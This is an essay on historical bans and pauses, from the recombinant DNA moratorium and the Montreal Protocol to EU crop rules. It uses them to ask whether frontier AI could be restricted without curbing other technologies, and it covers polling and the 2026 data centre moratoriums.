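In the early 1970s biologists learned to join genes from different species, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some feared the technique might turn a harmless microbe into one that caused cancer or resisted antibiotics. In July 1974 a group led by the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues to stop certain experiments until an international conference had considered the risks. Many scientists protested, but Berg and Singer (1995) report in *The recombinant DNA controversy* that the moratorium was "universally observed".

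The conference met at Asilomar in California in February 1975, and most of those present agreed to resume the work under strict rules. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued its rules in 1976. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, the rules matched precautions to experiments, with physical precautions ranging from ordinary good laboratory practice to airlocks and showers on leaving. For riskier work, scientists also had to use bacteria weakened so that only about one in 100 million should survive outside the laboratory.

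Congress passed no law, but the NIH paid for most of the research, so it could enforce the rules by withholding money. It relaxed the rules as experience showed that the dangers were minimal. By 1995 most of these experiments were unregulated, and students at good high schools were doing some of them.

The biotechnology industry grew up at the same time. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique during the moratorium, Genentech started in 1976, and regulators approved insulin made by modified bacteria in 1982. Carlson (2019), in *Engineering Our Way to a Sustainable Bioeconomy*, put American biotechnology revenue at $388 billion or more in 2017, or 2 per cent of GDP. Carlson invests in biotechnology, and his comparison is generous, because revenue includes what companies spend on supplies and GDP does not. The total also includes $104 billion from genetically modified seeds and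 crops, including maize and soya that farmers would mostly have grown anyway. But an industry half that size would still be very large.

Local rules may even have helped the biotechnology industry. MIT's *Beneath the biotech boom* (2025) describes research by the historian Robin Scheffler on Cambridge, Massachusetts, which adopted somewhat stricter rules than the federal ones in 1977. Companies stayed, partly because banks were more willing to lend for factories when they knew what the city would allow. When officials accidentally left the rules out of the published bylaws, one of the companies, Biogen, reminded the city to restore them. Some companies did look for places with looser rules, mostly in California.

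The moratorium is a good precedent for a short pause followed by rules that officials can relax. It is a much weaker precedent for a long ban, because scientists stopped only some experiments, for about seven months. They also depended on the same funder and had few products to protect. When the Future of Life Institute asked for a six-month pause in 2023, AI companies had no common funder and a great deal of money at stake.

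### Things that few people wanted

After Scottish scientists cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996, most countries banned or condemned human cloning. Sandberg thinks the restriction has worked because very few people want a clone. Related research continued, and in 2006 the Japanese biologist Shinya Yamanaka reset adult mouse cells to something like their embryonic state without using an embryo, which gave researchers a less controversial source of stem cells.

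Nearly all governments opposed cloning babies, but at the United Nations some insisted on also banning the cloning of embryos for medical research. They could not agree on a binding treaty, and in 2005 the General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration instead. In the United States, a separate 1996 law barred federal funding for research that destroys human embryos. Scientists continued with private money, and some states offered funding to keep them.

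Blinding lasers were also unpopular, even with armies. In October 1995 governments agreed to ban laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, and the ban took effect in July 1998. The International Committee of the Red Cross pointed out that this was the first time states had banned a weapon before its use in battle since they outlawed exploding bullets in 1868. Armies have since developed lasers that dazzle people temporarily, which the ban doesn't clearly cover.

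The ban on blinding laser weapons had little effect on other uses of lasers because it covers only that purpose. American regulators approved the first laser for correcting short sight in the same month that governments agreed on the ban. A ban of this kind would be much harder to write for AGI, because an AI that could do most intellectual work would have both good and bad uses.

### Ozone

The Montreal Protocol is a better test because people did want the products. Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, air conditioners and aerosol sprays before scientists found that they were destroying the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. Berger and Oehlsen point out that no company or country had a reason to stop making them on its own, which is also how many people in AI describe their own race.

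In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, governments agreed to cut production of CFCs, and they soon turned the cuts into a ban. Rich countries stopped nearly all production by 1996 and poorer ones by 2010. Members restricted trade with countries that stayed out, so joining was usually cheaper. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the rise to eastern China. Emissions fell again after Chinese officials cracked down.

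Customers wanted cold food and cool rooms, and chemical companies could provide these with other gases. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, supported a treaty once it expected to sell the replacements. Governments also let companies use CFCs in asthma inhalers for years after banning them in refrigerators. But when the United States banned the old inhalers at the end of 2008, patients paid nearly twice as much for the new ones. Many of the replacement gases also warm the climate, so governments agreed in 2016 to cut those too.

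The ozone case is the most encouraging precedent for people who hope narrow AI and better medical research can replace AGI. But those substitutes would have to meet most of the demand for AGI, and general models have recently produced results that narrow tools have not.

### Dangerous pathogens and mirror bacteria

In October 2014 the American government paused new funding for gain-of-function research on influenza and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, because such experiments can make viruses more dangerous. It lifted the pause in December 2017 and began reviewing proposals one by one. Berger and Oehlsen think this was plausibly a case of neglecting safety.

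President Trump stopped the funding again in May 2025 with an executive order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, the order came one day before an earlier policy was due to take effect, and universities had already prepared for it. The order gave officials 120 days to write a replacement, but they took well over a year.

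The new policy appeared in July 2026. It bars federal money for seven kinds of experiment, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu (虎嗅网) about the controversy over the rules. These include helping a pathogen to spread or escape the immune system, and recreating extinct pathogens such as the 1918 influenza virus. The policy seems to cover all pathogens, whereas earlier rules focused on those that could cause a pandemic. Universities that break it can lose their funding and get no new federal life-science grants for five years.

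This restriction has already affected research that few people consider dangerous. The 40 projects that officials paused in 2025 remain paused. About half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, and officials have also stopped some work on antibodies. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter controls, fears that the vague wording could make the policy too loose in some cases and too strict in others. *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (Martonicz, 2026) reports warnings from infectious-disease experts that the policy could leave the country less ready for an outbreak.

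The policy also has gaps. Officials can withhold federal money, but they need a new law to restrict research that companies or private donors pay for. A laboratory in another country can carry on if it doesn't need American money.

Scientists asked for a restriction on mirror bacteria before anyone could make them. In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had hoped to build mirror-image cells themselves, warned in the journal *Science* that such bacteria could threaten people, animals and plants. They thought it would take at least ten years to make the bacteria and asked colleagues not to try unless strong evidence showed it was safe. They wanted work on mirror-image molecules to continue, since these last longer in the body and can make good medicines.

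The American policy of July 2026 bans seven categories, including mirror life. No government had passed a law against mirror life by September 2026, and scientists disagree about whether it should be banned yet. Researchers have followed the call for restraint so far, but this is weak evidence that one technology can be slowed while others advance, because nobody knows how to make the bacteria.

### Two restrictions that spread

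After the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979, American regulators demanded better training, clearer control rooms and proper emergency plans to make reactors safer. They did not intend to end construction, but utilities had to redesign half-built plants at a time when high interest rates made every year of delay expensive. The accident caused only part of the decline in construction, since orders were already falling. Utilities met much of the growing demand for electricity with coal, which is far deadlier than nuclear power.

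The loss of support also affected safer designs. In April 1986, engineers at a government laboratory in Idaho deliberately cut off the cooling pumps of an experimental reactor, and it shut itself down without damage. Congress ended the programme in 1994, partly because of worries about plutonium. The American slowdown did not stop construction everywhere. France raised the share of its electricity that came from nuclear power from about a quarter in 1980 to about three-quarters in 1990.

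The European Union approved no new genetically modified crops between 1998 and 2004. It has since had a system for approving them, but European farmers grow only one, a type of maize grown mostly in Spain. In the United States, by contrast, modified varieties made up over 95 per cent of the sugar beet crop within two years of approval, according to Planetary Technologies' *Bioeconomy Dashboard* (2023).

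Plant research suffered along with farming. Applications to run field trials in Europe fell by about three-quarters between 1998 and 2001. In 2012 the German chemical company BASF moved the headquarters of its plant science business to North Carolina, citing a lack of acceptance in Europe. In 2018 the European Court of Justice ruled that the EU's rules on genetically modified crops also applied to crops made with newer gene-editing methods, which can make very small changes without adding foreign DNA. Negotiators did not agree to relax the rules for many such crops until December 2025.

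European medicine was largely unaffected. Novo Nordisk, a Danish company that makes insulin with modified yeast, briefly became the most valuable company in Europe in 2023. Regulators had treated medicines separately from crops, but they could not easily separate new plant-breeding methods from old ones, because the law defined a modified crop by how breeders had made it. Berg and Singer complained as early as 1995 that plants with precise, known changes faced stricter rules than traditionally bred plants, whose genetic changes nobody had identified.

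A limit on the computing used to train AI has the same weakness, since it applies regardless of a model's purpose. Officials would need the power to exempt harmless models quickly, as the NIH had with recombinant DNA.

The table sets out all eight cases.

| Technology | Restriction | Did it hold? | A neighbouring field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Pause on some experiments, July 1974 to February 1975, then rules from 1976 | Yes, until scientists lifted the pause | US biotechnology revenue grew from almost nothing in 1980 to $388 billion in 2017 |
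| Human reproductive cloning | Bans in most countries, mainly since 1997 | Yes, so far | US births through IVF rose from about 20,000 in 1996 to over 90,000 in 2022 |
| Ozone-depleting chemicals | Treaty of 1987, with production ending by 1996 in rich countries and 2010 elsewhere | Almost entirely | World sales of air conditioners nearly quadrupled from 1990 to 2016 |
| Blinding lasers | Ban agreed in 1995, in force from 1998 | Yes, though dazzling weapons exist | Surgeons have done tens of millions of laser eye operations |
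| Gain-of-function research | US funding pause from 2014 to 2017, ban since May 2025 | For three years the first time | The budget of the main US funder of infectious-disease research rose from $4.4 billion in 2014 to $4.9 billion in 2017, but 40 projects stopped in 2025 |
| Mirror bacteria | Scientists' call since December 2024, US funding ban in 2026 | Yes, but nobody can make them yet | Too early to measure |
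| US nuclear power | Stricter rules after 1979 | No new construction approvals between 1978 and 2012 | Coal power nearly doubled from 1979 to 2007 |
| Genetically modified crops in the EU | No approvals from 1998 to 2004, strict rules since | Yes | Applications for field trials fell by about three-quarters from 1998 to 2001 |

Most of the neighbouring fields grew, which counts against the one-dial view that a society can only be more or less permissive towards technology as a whole. However, the growth in coal power was not a good outcome, and the fall in European field trials is what critics of selective slowing would predict. The eight cases are also not a random sample, since people tend to remember bans that worked or did obvious harm.

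### Sandberg's conditions

Sandberg looked at a wider range of cases, including failures. In the 1990s the American government tried to limit the export of strong encryption, but programmers could send the code anywhere. Decades of drug laws have not stopped people making and taking drugs, though they drastically reduced scientific research on them.

He concludes that a ban can work under three conditions:

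1. The technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure, or its use is obvious.
2. Few people want it.
3. One authority can decide on the ban and enforce it.

For now, frontier AI meets the infrastructure condition. *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree*, an October 2026 article in Fortune, lists four companies' planned capital spending for the year, which totals as much as $740 billion: about $220 billion at Amazon, up to $205 billion at Alphabet, about $170 billion at Microsoft and up to $145 billion at Meta. Most of it goes to data centres, though some has nothing to do with AI. The Manhattan Project cost roughly $30 billion in today's money, about two weeks of these companies' spending. Inspectors could find the largest sites from satellite photographs and electricity records.

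It is harder to tell what the chips inside a data center are doing, because companies can use the same chips to train a new model or run an old one. Anyone with a copy of a finished model can also send the file abroad, as programmers did with encryption. Bostrom asks what would have happened if people could have made an atomic bomb from glass, metal and a battery, and he doubts that any government could have kept such a recipe secret. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Frontier AI is now closer to the real bomb in how hard it is to make, but it gets easier each year as training becomes cheaper.

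AI does not meet the condition about demand. More than a billion people use it, investors expect enormous profits from machines that could do most paid work, and governments fear falling behind rivals militarily. Many users would be satisfied with today's models, so they would resist a halt to frontier training less than a ban on AI. But a halt would still deprive companies of the profits they hope to earn from AGI.

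Perhaps a dozen companies are serious competitors in developing advanced AI, and nearly all of them answer to Washington or Beijing. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have the strongest public models, xAI and Meta are also trying to compete at the frontier, and the best Chinese developers are some months behind. The chip supply is even more concentrated. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. A few governments could therefore enforce a limit on AGI development if they agreed on one, but no government could do so alone for long.

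Nuclear weapons are probably the closest precedent, since they too need large, visible plants, several states want them badly and no single authority controls them. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Meanwhile, the world's nuclear electricity output rose from under 100 terawatt-hours in 1970, when the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect, to more than 2,600 in 2024. Governments have slowed the spread of one technology for over half a century while a closely related one grew. Sandberg thinks they did this more through political pressure than through law.

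But a country that gives up nuclear weapons loses no income, and it can often rely on an ally's weapons. A country that gave up AGI while others built it might fall behind in both wealth and military power. The treaty also only limited how many countries had the bomb, and those that already had it kept improving theirs. For anyone who thinks a single misaligned superintelligence could kill everyone, a similar limit on AGI would not be strict enough.

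Sandberg adds that bans affect research and commerce more than the technology itself. Researchers mostly work openly for organisations that obey the law, and businesses avoid lawsuits and uncertain rules. AI companies depend on investors and enormous building projects, so even an imperfect ban could slow them a great deal. He also stresses that none of the bans he studied prevented every violation. Illegally releasing a few tonnes of CFCs does little harm, because damage to the ozone layer builds up gradually. But if one secret project could build a dangerous superintelligence, a single violation might be enough to cause a disaster. For now, such a project would need a very large number of chips, which gives inspectors a fair chance of finding it.

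### A tool for nearly every other field

The historical cases are least useful for judging how much a halt to AGI would hold back other fields, because none of the restricted technologies was a tool for nearly every other field. The National Academies, which advise the American government on science, distinguish biotechnology, which affects parts of the production process in many industries, from general-purpose technologies such as electricity and computing, which affect every part of the industries that use them. They put AI tools in the second group. Refrigeration and eye surgery grew partly because they depended little on what governments had banned. Refrigerator makers could replace CFCs with another gas and change little else, and eye surgeons never needed blinding weapons.

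Recombinant DNA comes closest to AI in the breadth of its uses. Berg and Singer wrote in 1995 that it dominated research in biology and had reached fields as distant as palaeontology and forensic science. If the moratorium had lasted until then, all of that work would have suffered, along with the biotechnology industry. The moratorium did little harm because it was short and because scientists found, after resuming work, that the dangers were small. Researchers might not get such reassuring results from a pause in AI, and supporters of the except-AGI position would then want to extend the pause.

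Genetic modification was also a tool for European plant breeders, and related research shrank more clearly in their case than in the other seven. Mathematicians, programmers and physicists now use general AI models in their daily work. Researchers in many fields are already waiting for the next model, whereas only a few laboratories were waiting to use recombinant DNA in 1974. A long halt in frontier AI development would therefore probably hold back neighbouring fields more than any restriction in the table did.

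## Can politics restrict AI without turning against technology in general?

Even a carefully written limit on frontier AI could lead to restrictions on other technologies. Voters who come to fear one technology may distrust others, and officials who gain the power to stop one kind of project may use it against other kinds. The one-dial view holds that this will always happen, because a society can only be more or less permissive towards technology as a whole. If this view is right, no government can carry out the except-AGI position, even if the case for it is sound.

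Zvi Mowshowitz, the blogger behind Balsa Research, reconstructed this view in his essay "The Dial of Progress" (June 2023). He admired Tyler Cowen and Marc Andreessen, and was puzzled by how weak he found the arguments in Cowen's response to a public statement on the risk of extinction from AI and in Andreessen's "Why AI Will Save the World". He guessed that Cowen and Andreessen cared less about whether each argument was sound than about how it would affect public attitudes.

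### How a single dial would work

On this view, every decision about a permit or licence makes society slightly more or less permissive toward technology in general. Being more permissive brings more homes, energy and discoveries, along with more accidents and lost jobs, while being less permissive prevents some of the accidents but leaves everybody poorer. Public debate is too crude to make exceptions, so people treat a warning that AI might kill everyone as another complaint about progress.

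Trying to make the exception would then increase resistance to housing, energy and medicine. It would also bring new AI rules, but these would favour established companies and address everyday complaints, so they would not prevent a catastrophe. Someone who believes this will publicly praise progress in every field and discuss the risk of extinction only in private, with laboratories and officials who can act discreetly.

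Mowshowitz was guessing at motives, and one commenter asked how his theory fit with Andreessen's opposition to new housing. In 2022 Andreessen and his wife wrote to officials in Atherton, a rich Californian town, objecting to plans that would have allowed blocks of flats there. His case suggests that a person can want more of nearly everything and still make an exception.

Some accelerationists hold a blunter version. *The Enemies of Progress*, published by From the New World, treats the fears of factory machines, nuclear power, genetically modified crops and AI as a single recurring panic that ends in authoritarian control. Matthew Barnett's claim that governments usually over-regulate leads to a similar suspicion of new rules. *The Enemies of Progress* exaggerates the history when it blames American regulators for a 50-year ban on new nuclear plants, because they licensed four reactors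 in 2012. But it also describes how restrictions can spread regardless of public mood. Scientists who try to turn a discovery into a product run into rules on energy or copyright written for other purposes. A rule aimed at AI could restrict other fields in the same way.

Mowshowitz's main evidence is the Covid-19 pandemic. Few people weighed the costs and benefits of each precaution. Most joined either a camp that wanted more of every precaution or one that wanted normal life back. Yet advice on masks, surfaces and outdoor meetings did improve, because some people kept supporting the sensible version of a precaution while opposing the silly one. One commenter blamed much of this crudeness on leaders, some of whom had said masks didn't work when they meant that hospitals needed the limited supply more.

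Another commenter argued that politics will treat technology as a single issue if enough people do, and as several separate issues if enough people refuse to. This is a good point about attitudes, but institutions can also tie technologies together, whatever people believe about progress. For example, opponents can use an environmental review law that applies to every large building against flats, solar farms and data centres alike.

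### The bargain Mowshowitz offered

Mowshowitz thinks the one-dial view is incomplete but partly true. If a single dial controlled all technological progress, he would turn it all the way up, even though he thinks AI might kill everyone. He expects a prosperous society to make better decisions about AI, because people with something to look forward to will make sacrifices to protect it. If AI had its own dial, he would expect progress on everything else to reduce the pressure to advance AI. He thinks some people defend AI so fiercely because they have lost the fight over housing and energy and see AI as their last hope.

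This reasoning may fail if AGI arrives soon, because new homes and power stations take years to make people richer and calmer. Another commenter drew the opposite lesson from the same premise, arguing that AGI is coming soon whether people cheer or boo, and that booing delays it a little and makes a good outcome more likely. So even if politics can only encourage or discourage technology as a whole, the right choice depends on how dangerous AGI is and how soon it will arrive.

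Mowshowitz then proposed some trades. People worried about AI would campaign harder for housing, transport, energy, immigration, health care and science, and would acknowledge the everyday uses of AI. Advocates of progress would also put more effort into those fields. Both sides would look for AI rules that work, instead of one side demanding rules in general and the other insisting that good ones are impossible. He was also open to asking for less slowing of AI and more spending on safety, and to doing more of the work privately with companies and officials. Cowen, who had said he was tired of discussing extinction, could decline to discuss it.

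Nobody could agree to such a bargain on behalf of either side, and there is little evidence of one. *The AI safety movement needs normies*, a 2026 article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, reports that Leading the Future, a network of political funds backed by investors and AI executives, has raised more than $75 million to support the AI industry. Andreessen's investment firm is one of its main donors.

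### Crawford's alternative

Jason Crawford, the progress writer whom Berger and Oehlsen quote, worries about who joins a safety campaign. In *A plea for solutionism on AI safety* (The Roots of Progress), he uses a phrase from economics, "bootleggers and Baptists". American Baptists wanted to ban Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers wanted the ban because it helped their business. Crawford thinks opposition to a new technology usually attracts both kinds of people. In the 1820s, before any passenger railway used locomotives, one British commentator wanted Parliament to limit trains to eight or nine miles an hour.

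He nevertheless tells people who love technology not to dismiss the dangers of AI. He wants them to look for the dangers eagerly and solve them, as engineers did with seat belts and doctors with clinical trials. He also thinks this is the only approach that can succeed politically. People are already worried and want something done, so if nobody offers a plan that lets AI development continue, they will choose one that stops it.

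The bans that American towns have since adopted fit that forecast. The weakness of Crawford's plan is its reliance on "solving" the problem. Car makers learned from crashes, but Yudkowsky and Soares think a misaligned superintelligence may allow no second attempt. In their view, the plan works only if somebody finds the answer in time. Opponents of caution also attract self-interested allies, as Leading the Future shows.

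### Do people who dislike AI dislike everything else?

Americans' support for nuclear power has grown along with their concern about AI, which suggests that worry about one technology need not reduce support for others. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37 per cent in 2021 to 50 per cent in 2025, while the share who favoured more nuclear plants rose from 43 per cent in 2020 to 59 per cent in 2025. Pew Research Center (2026) reports that 54 per cent of Republicans and 38 per cent of Democrats want the federal government to encourage nuclear power, up from 42 and 32 per cent in 2022.

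In a March 2026 survey, Gallup found that 71 per cent of Americans would oppose an AI data centre in their area, 48 per cent strongly (Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*). Only 53 per cent would oppose a nuclear plant in the same survey. Gallup's *Less Support in U.S. for Solar, Wind Energy; More for Nuclear* (2026) reports that 45 per cent would favour one.

Since 45 per cent of Americans favour a local reactor and 71 per cent oppose a local data centre, at least 16 per cent must do both. If the two answers were unrelated, about 32 per cent would. So a sizeable group already wants more of one large, frightening technology and less of another. By the same method, at least 24 per cent oppose both facilities.

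The two kinds of opposition do go together to some extent:

- Women are more likely than men to oppose a nuclear plant, by 67 per cent to 38, and more likely to oppose a data centre strongly, by 55 per cent to 43.
- Democrats are more opposed than Republicans to both.
- Among people who worry about the environment, 78 per cent oppose a local data centre, compared with 52 per cent of those who don't.

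People therefore have something like a general wariness, but even those without environmental worries tend to oppose data centres. Adults under 35 are about evenly split on a local nuclear reactor and most people over 55 oppose one, but young and old are about equally hostile to data centres.

Energy opinion also follows party more closely than it follows any attitude to technology. Gallup found that since 2021 support for putting more emphasis on solar power has fallen by seven points and on wind by eleven, and the long decline has been among Republicans. Over the same five years, Democrats became ten points more likely to want more emphasis on nuclear power, although they are the most strongly opposed to data centres. A campaign against AI may therefore do more damage by tying the issue to one party, whose opponents would then defend AI out of loyalty, than by turning people against technology.

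In a November 2021 Pew survey, Americans judged new technologies quite differently, even two that both use AI. About 46 per cent said police use of facial recognition would be good for society, compared with 26 per cent for driverless cars and 13 per cent for computer chips implanted in the brain. Opinion on editing babies' genes to prevent disease split almost evenly between good and bad, and the largest group was unsure.

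Most people support restricting superhuman AI when pollsters ask about it directly. A 2025 poll for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such restrictions, found that 64 per cent of Americans thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proved safe, or that nobody should ever do so. This support may be shallow. Transformer cites a 2025 poll in which existential risk came last among people's concerns about AI in every demographic group.

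### The campaign against data centres

Most actual restrictions concern data centres. Bernie Sanders endorsed a national moratorium in December 2025 for reasons that included jobs and children's development, Davidson reports. In February 2026, on the day Denver's mayor announced a local moratorium, his office issued a statement adding concerns about land, water, electricity prices and the possibility that AI could escape human control.

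Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a federal bill, the AI Data Center Moratorium Act, in March. By then, more than 100 communities had adopted moratoriums and 12 states were considering them, according to Sanders's office (*Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version in June, according to her office (*Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). PBS reported that most lawmakers in both parties had rejected the idea, so the bill has little chance for now.

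States went further. Maine's legislature passed a moratorium in April, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it. She supported a pause and would have signed the bill if it had exempted a project at a former paper mill in the town of Jay, according to her office (*Governor Mills Announces Decision on LD 307*). The House then voted 72 to 65 to override her, short of the two-thirds it needed (Budion (2026), *Despite initial support, Legislature fails to override Mills’ veto*). New York became the first state with a moratorium on 14 July, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed an order (Inside Climate News, *New York Becomes First State in the Nation to Pause New Hyperscale*).

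The three measures differ a good deal.

| | New York's order | Maine's vetoed bill | Sanders's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites covered | 50 megawatts or more | More than 20 megawatts | Any site running AI at scale, and others above 20 megawatts with very dense or liquid-cooled servers |
| Length | One year | Until November 2027 | Until Congress passes laws on safety, jobs, electricity bills, climate and more |
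| Exemptions | Manufacturing, research, education and health care | Not the mill project the governor wanted | None for research |

Beveridge & Diamond's *New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers* (2026) and Rockland County Business Journal's *Governor Hochul Signs Executive Order Imposing One-Year Moratorium On Large Data Centers* describe New York's order. Its exemptions protect much of what supporters of the except-AGI position want to speed up, but Sanders's bill does not. The bill would stop the government building another supercomputer like El Capitan, which simulates nuclear weapons at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, even if the new machine never ran an AI model, because El Capitan is liquid-cooled and draws about 30 megawatts.

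In November, local voters favoured limits on data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, and approved five complete bans and twelve partial ones (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development*). The exception was a town in North Dakota that rejected a review requirement for certain developments. Voters in ten states were concerned about electricity costs, local control and the speed of AI construction (Betz, 2026, *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*).

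### Housing and power in the same places

New York is the best test of the one-dial view, because one governor made all the decisions within about a year. In June 2025 Hochul told the state's power authority to develop at least one gigawatt of new nuclear capacity. In December she signed the RAISE Act, which makes developers of frontier models publish safety plans and report serious incidents. *Environmental permitting changes bring the abundance agenda to housing in New York* (French, 2026) describes her abundance approach to "everything from energy to housing".

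Her main target was the state's environmental review law, SEQRA, which opponents of new homes use in lawsuits much as Californians use CEQA. The budget lawmakers agreed in May 2026 exempted most new housing from review, up to 500 flats a building in New York City and 300 in other urban areas, according to *New York State Budget Set to Remove Major Barrier to New Housing* (Mellins, 2026). Homes on farmland and undeveloped land still need a review.

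Seven weeks later Hochul's moratorium used the same law against data centres. State officials will prepare a general study of their effects under SEQRA, and incomplete permit applications will be left alone until it is done. The state loosened a law for one kind of building and applied it more strictly to another, which should be impossible if politics can only favour or oppose technology as a whole. California also eased rules on housing while restricting AI in autumn 2025, when Gavin Newsom signed Wiener's bills on both. Denver abolished its parking requirements for new buildings about six months before its mayor announced the data centre moratorium.

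Congress also treated the two issues independently, but with the opposite result. It ignored the moratorium bill and passed a housing act that removes some regulatory barriers to construction. The vote was 85 to 5 in the Senate and 358 to 32 in the House, according to NLIHC, a coalition that campaigns for affordable housing. The act became law in July without President Trump's signature. It also limits purchases of family homes by large investors, so it is not purely deregulatory (Orrick, *21st Century ROAD to Housing bill becomes law without president’s signature*, 2026).

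State legislatures have turned against data centres but not power stations. Among the data centre bills Tim Bernard reviewed, the share offering incentives to build fell from about 32 per cent in 2025 to 11 per cent in the 2026 sessions. Many of the remaining incentives are meant to reduce the harm data centres cause, for example by encouraging new nuclear plants (Bernard 2026, *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge*).

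Local decisions give the one-dial view more support. Ohio's voters approved three complete and eight partial bans on data centres in November. Since 2021, state law has let Ohio's counties keep out large wind and solar farms, and more than twenty of the 88 have done so. Maine passed a law in 2025 that lets builders put homes on smaller plots, but its voters had tried in 2021 to stop a power line carrying Canadian hydropower to Massachusetts. People who live near a proposed site bear the noise, the traffic and the changed view, while most of the benefit goes elsewhere, so they have the same reason to oppose a data centre, a solar farm or a block of flats.

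The reasons opponents give suggest that AI is often a minor part of their complaint. When Gallup asked them why they were opposed, half mentioned the use of resources, including 18 per cent each for water and energy. About one in five mentioned traffic, crowding or the loss of land, and a similar share mentioned higher bills and other economic costs. Most of the remaining concerns were about AI itself.

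None of these measures tests whether a government could restrict AGI without restricting other things. A company that can't build in Ohio can build in Texas, and the New York order doesn't affect models trained elsewhere. The cases do show that politicians can treat flats and data centres differently.

### Allies who want less of everything

The most energetic opponents of AI often also oppose the growth that supporters of the except-AGI position want. Sanders is the clearest example. In June 2024 the Senate voted 88 to 2 for a package that included measures to speed up the licensing of new reactors, and only he and Ed Markey of Massachusetts voted against it (Corbett, in *88-2*). In New York, some environmental groups opposed the housing exemption, calling the review law an "essential planning tool". Environmental campaigners are now pressing Hochul to sign a stricter data centre bill (Dalban,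 2026, in *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far*). The legislature approved that bill in June, and it includes its own one-year moratorium (French, 2026, in *New York lawmakers pass first-in-nation data center moratorium*).

The AI dangers that most worry Jeff Kaufman, who wrote *Conflicted on AI Politics*, are engineered pandemics, permanent surveillance states and machines in charge of critical systems. He left his job to work on one of these dangers. He also takes fears about unemployment, scams and cheating at school seriously. But he thinks people greatly exaggerate AI's use of energy and water, and that the answer in any case is to build solar farms and desalination plants. Gallup's respondents raised objections about water and energy most often.

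Kaufman accepts that successful movements need allies with very different values. For now, though, he still objects to arguments he thinks are wrong, while trying to be less adversarial and to emphasize points of agreement. This protects his credibility but does little to attract a large following.

*The AI safety movement needs normies* argues for a broad coalition. A San Francisco protest against the AI race in March 2026 drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First argues that the protests that matter will be about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres. He calls these the symptoms and says the disease is a few unaccountable investors and executives gathering enormous power. John Sherman, who runs a nonprofit that tries to explain extinction risk to the public, thinks campaigners have to take "side roads" to reach their destination.

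The commentator Anton Leicht expects a movement that takes up everybody's complaints to drop existential risk, because the demands that draw crowds, such as data centre moratoriums, don't necessarily make good policy. He thinks the AI safety community's best assets are its experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a clumsy mass movement could ruin both. A commenter on Mowshowitz's essay also warned that mass movements are hard to direct and make trades like Mowshowitz's more difficult, but thought a movement to shut down AI might arise whether or not people worried about extinction wanted it, and that it would be worse without them.

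Sanders's U.S. Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, is a fair test of Leicht's prediction, since Yudkowsky and Soares met Sanders in February 2026, the month before he announced it. The bill kept existential risk in its opening findings, which include the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI wipes out humanity and quote the call for a ban on superintelligence.

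The conditions for lifting the moratorium have much less to do with extinction. Congress would have to ensure that the government approves AI products before release, that policies prevent job losses from AI, and that companies share their wealth with the public. New data centres would not be allowed to raise electricity bills, worsen climate change or receive subsidies. They would have to create union jobs, and nearby communities could reject them.

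A supporter of the except-AGI position should find this bill both too broad and too narrow. Congress could learn that superintelligence was safe and still have to keep the moratorium because of a dispute about wages. The bill would also ban exports of computing hardware for large-scale AI to any country without comparable laws, which today means nearly every country. Yet Congress could meet every condition for ending the moratorium and leave the main danger in place. The approval rule covers products "before those products are released", so a company could train a dangerous model and use it inside its own laboratory without approval. During the moratorium, companies could continue training in the data centres they already have.

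Writing the restriction differently could avoid some of the damage. Giving neighbours a veto over data centres strengthens the habit of local refusal that also stops flats and solar farms. A limit on the computing used in a training run, like MIRI's, or a means of pausing industrial AI chips, like Buterin's, would not give planning boards new powers. Allies who dislike reactors could support such a law without gaining a way to block reactors. But most of the people who voted in Ohio would have little reason to campaign for it, because it would not lower their electricity bills or keep a data centre off the field next door.
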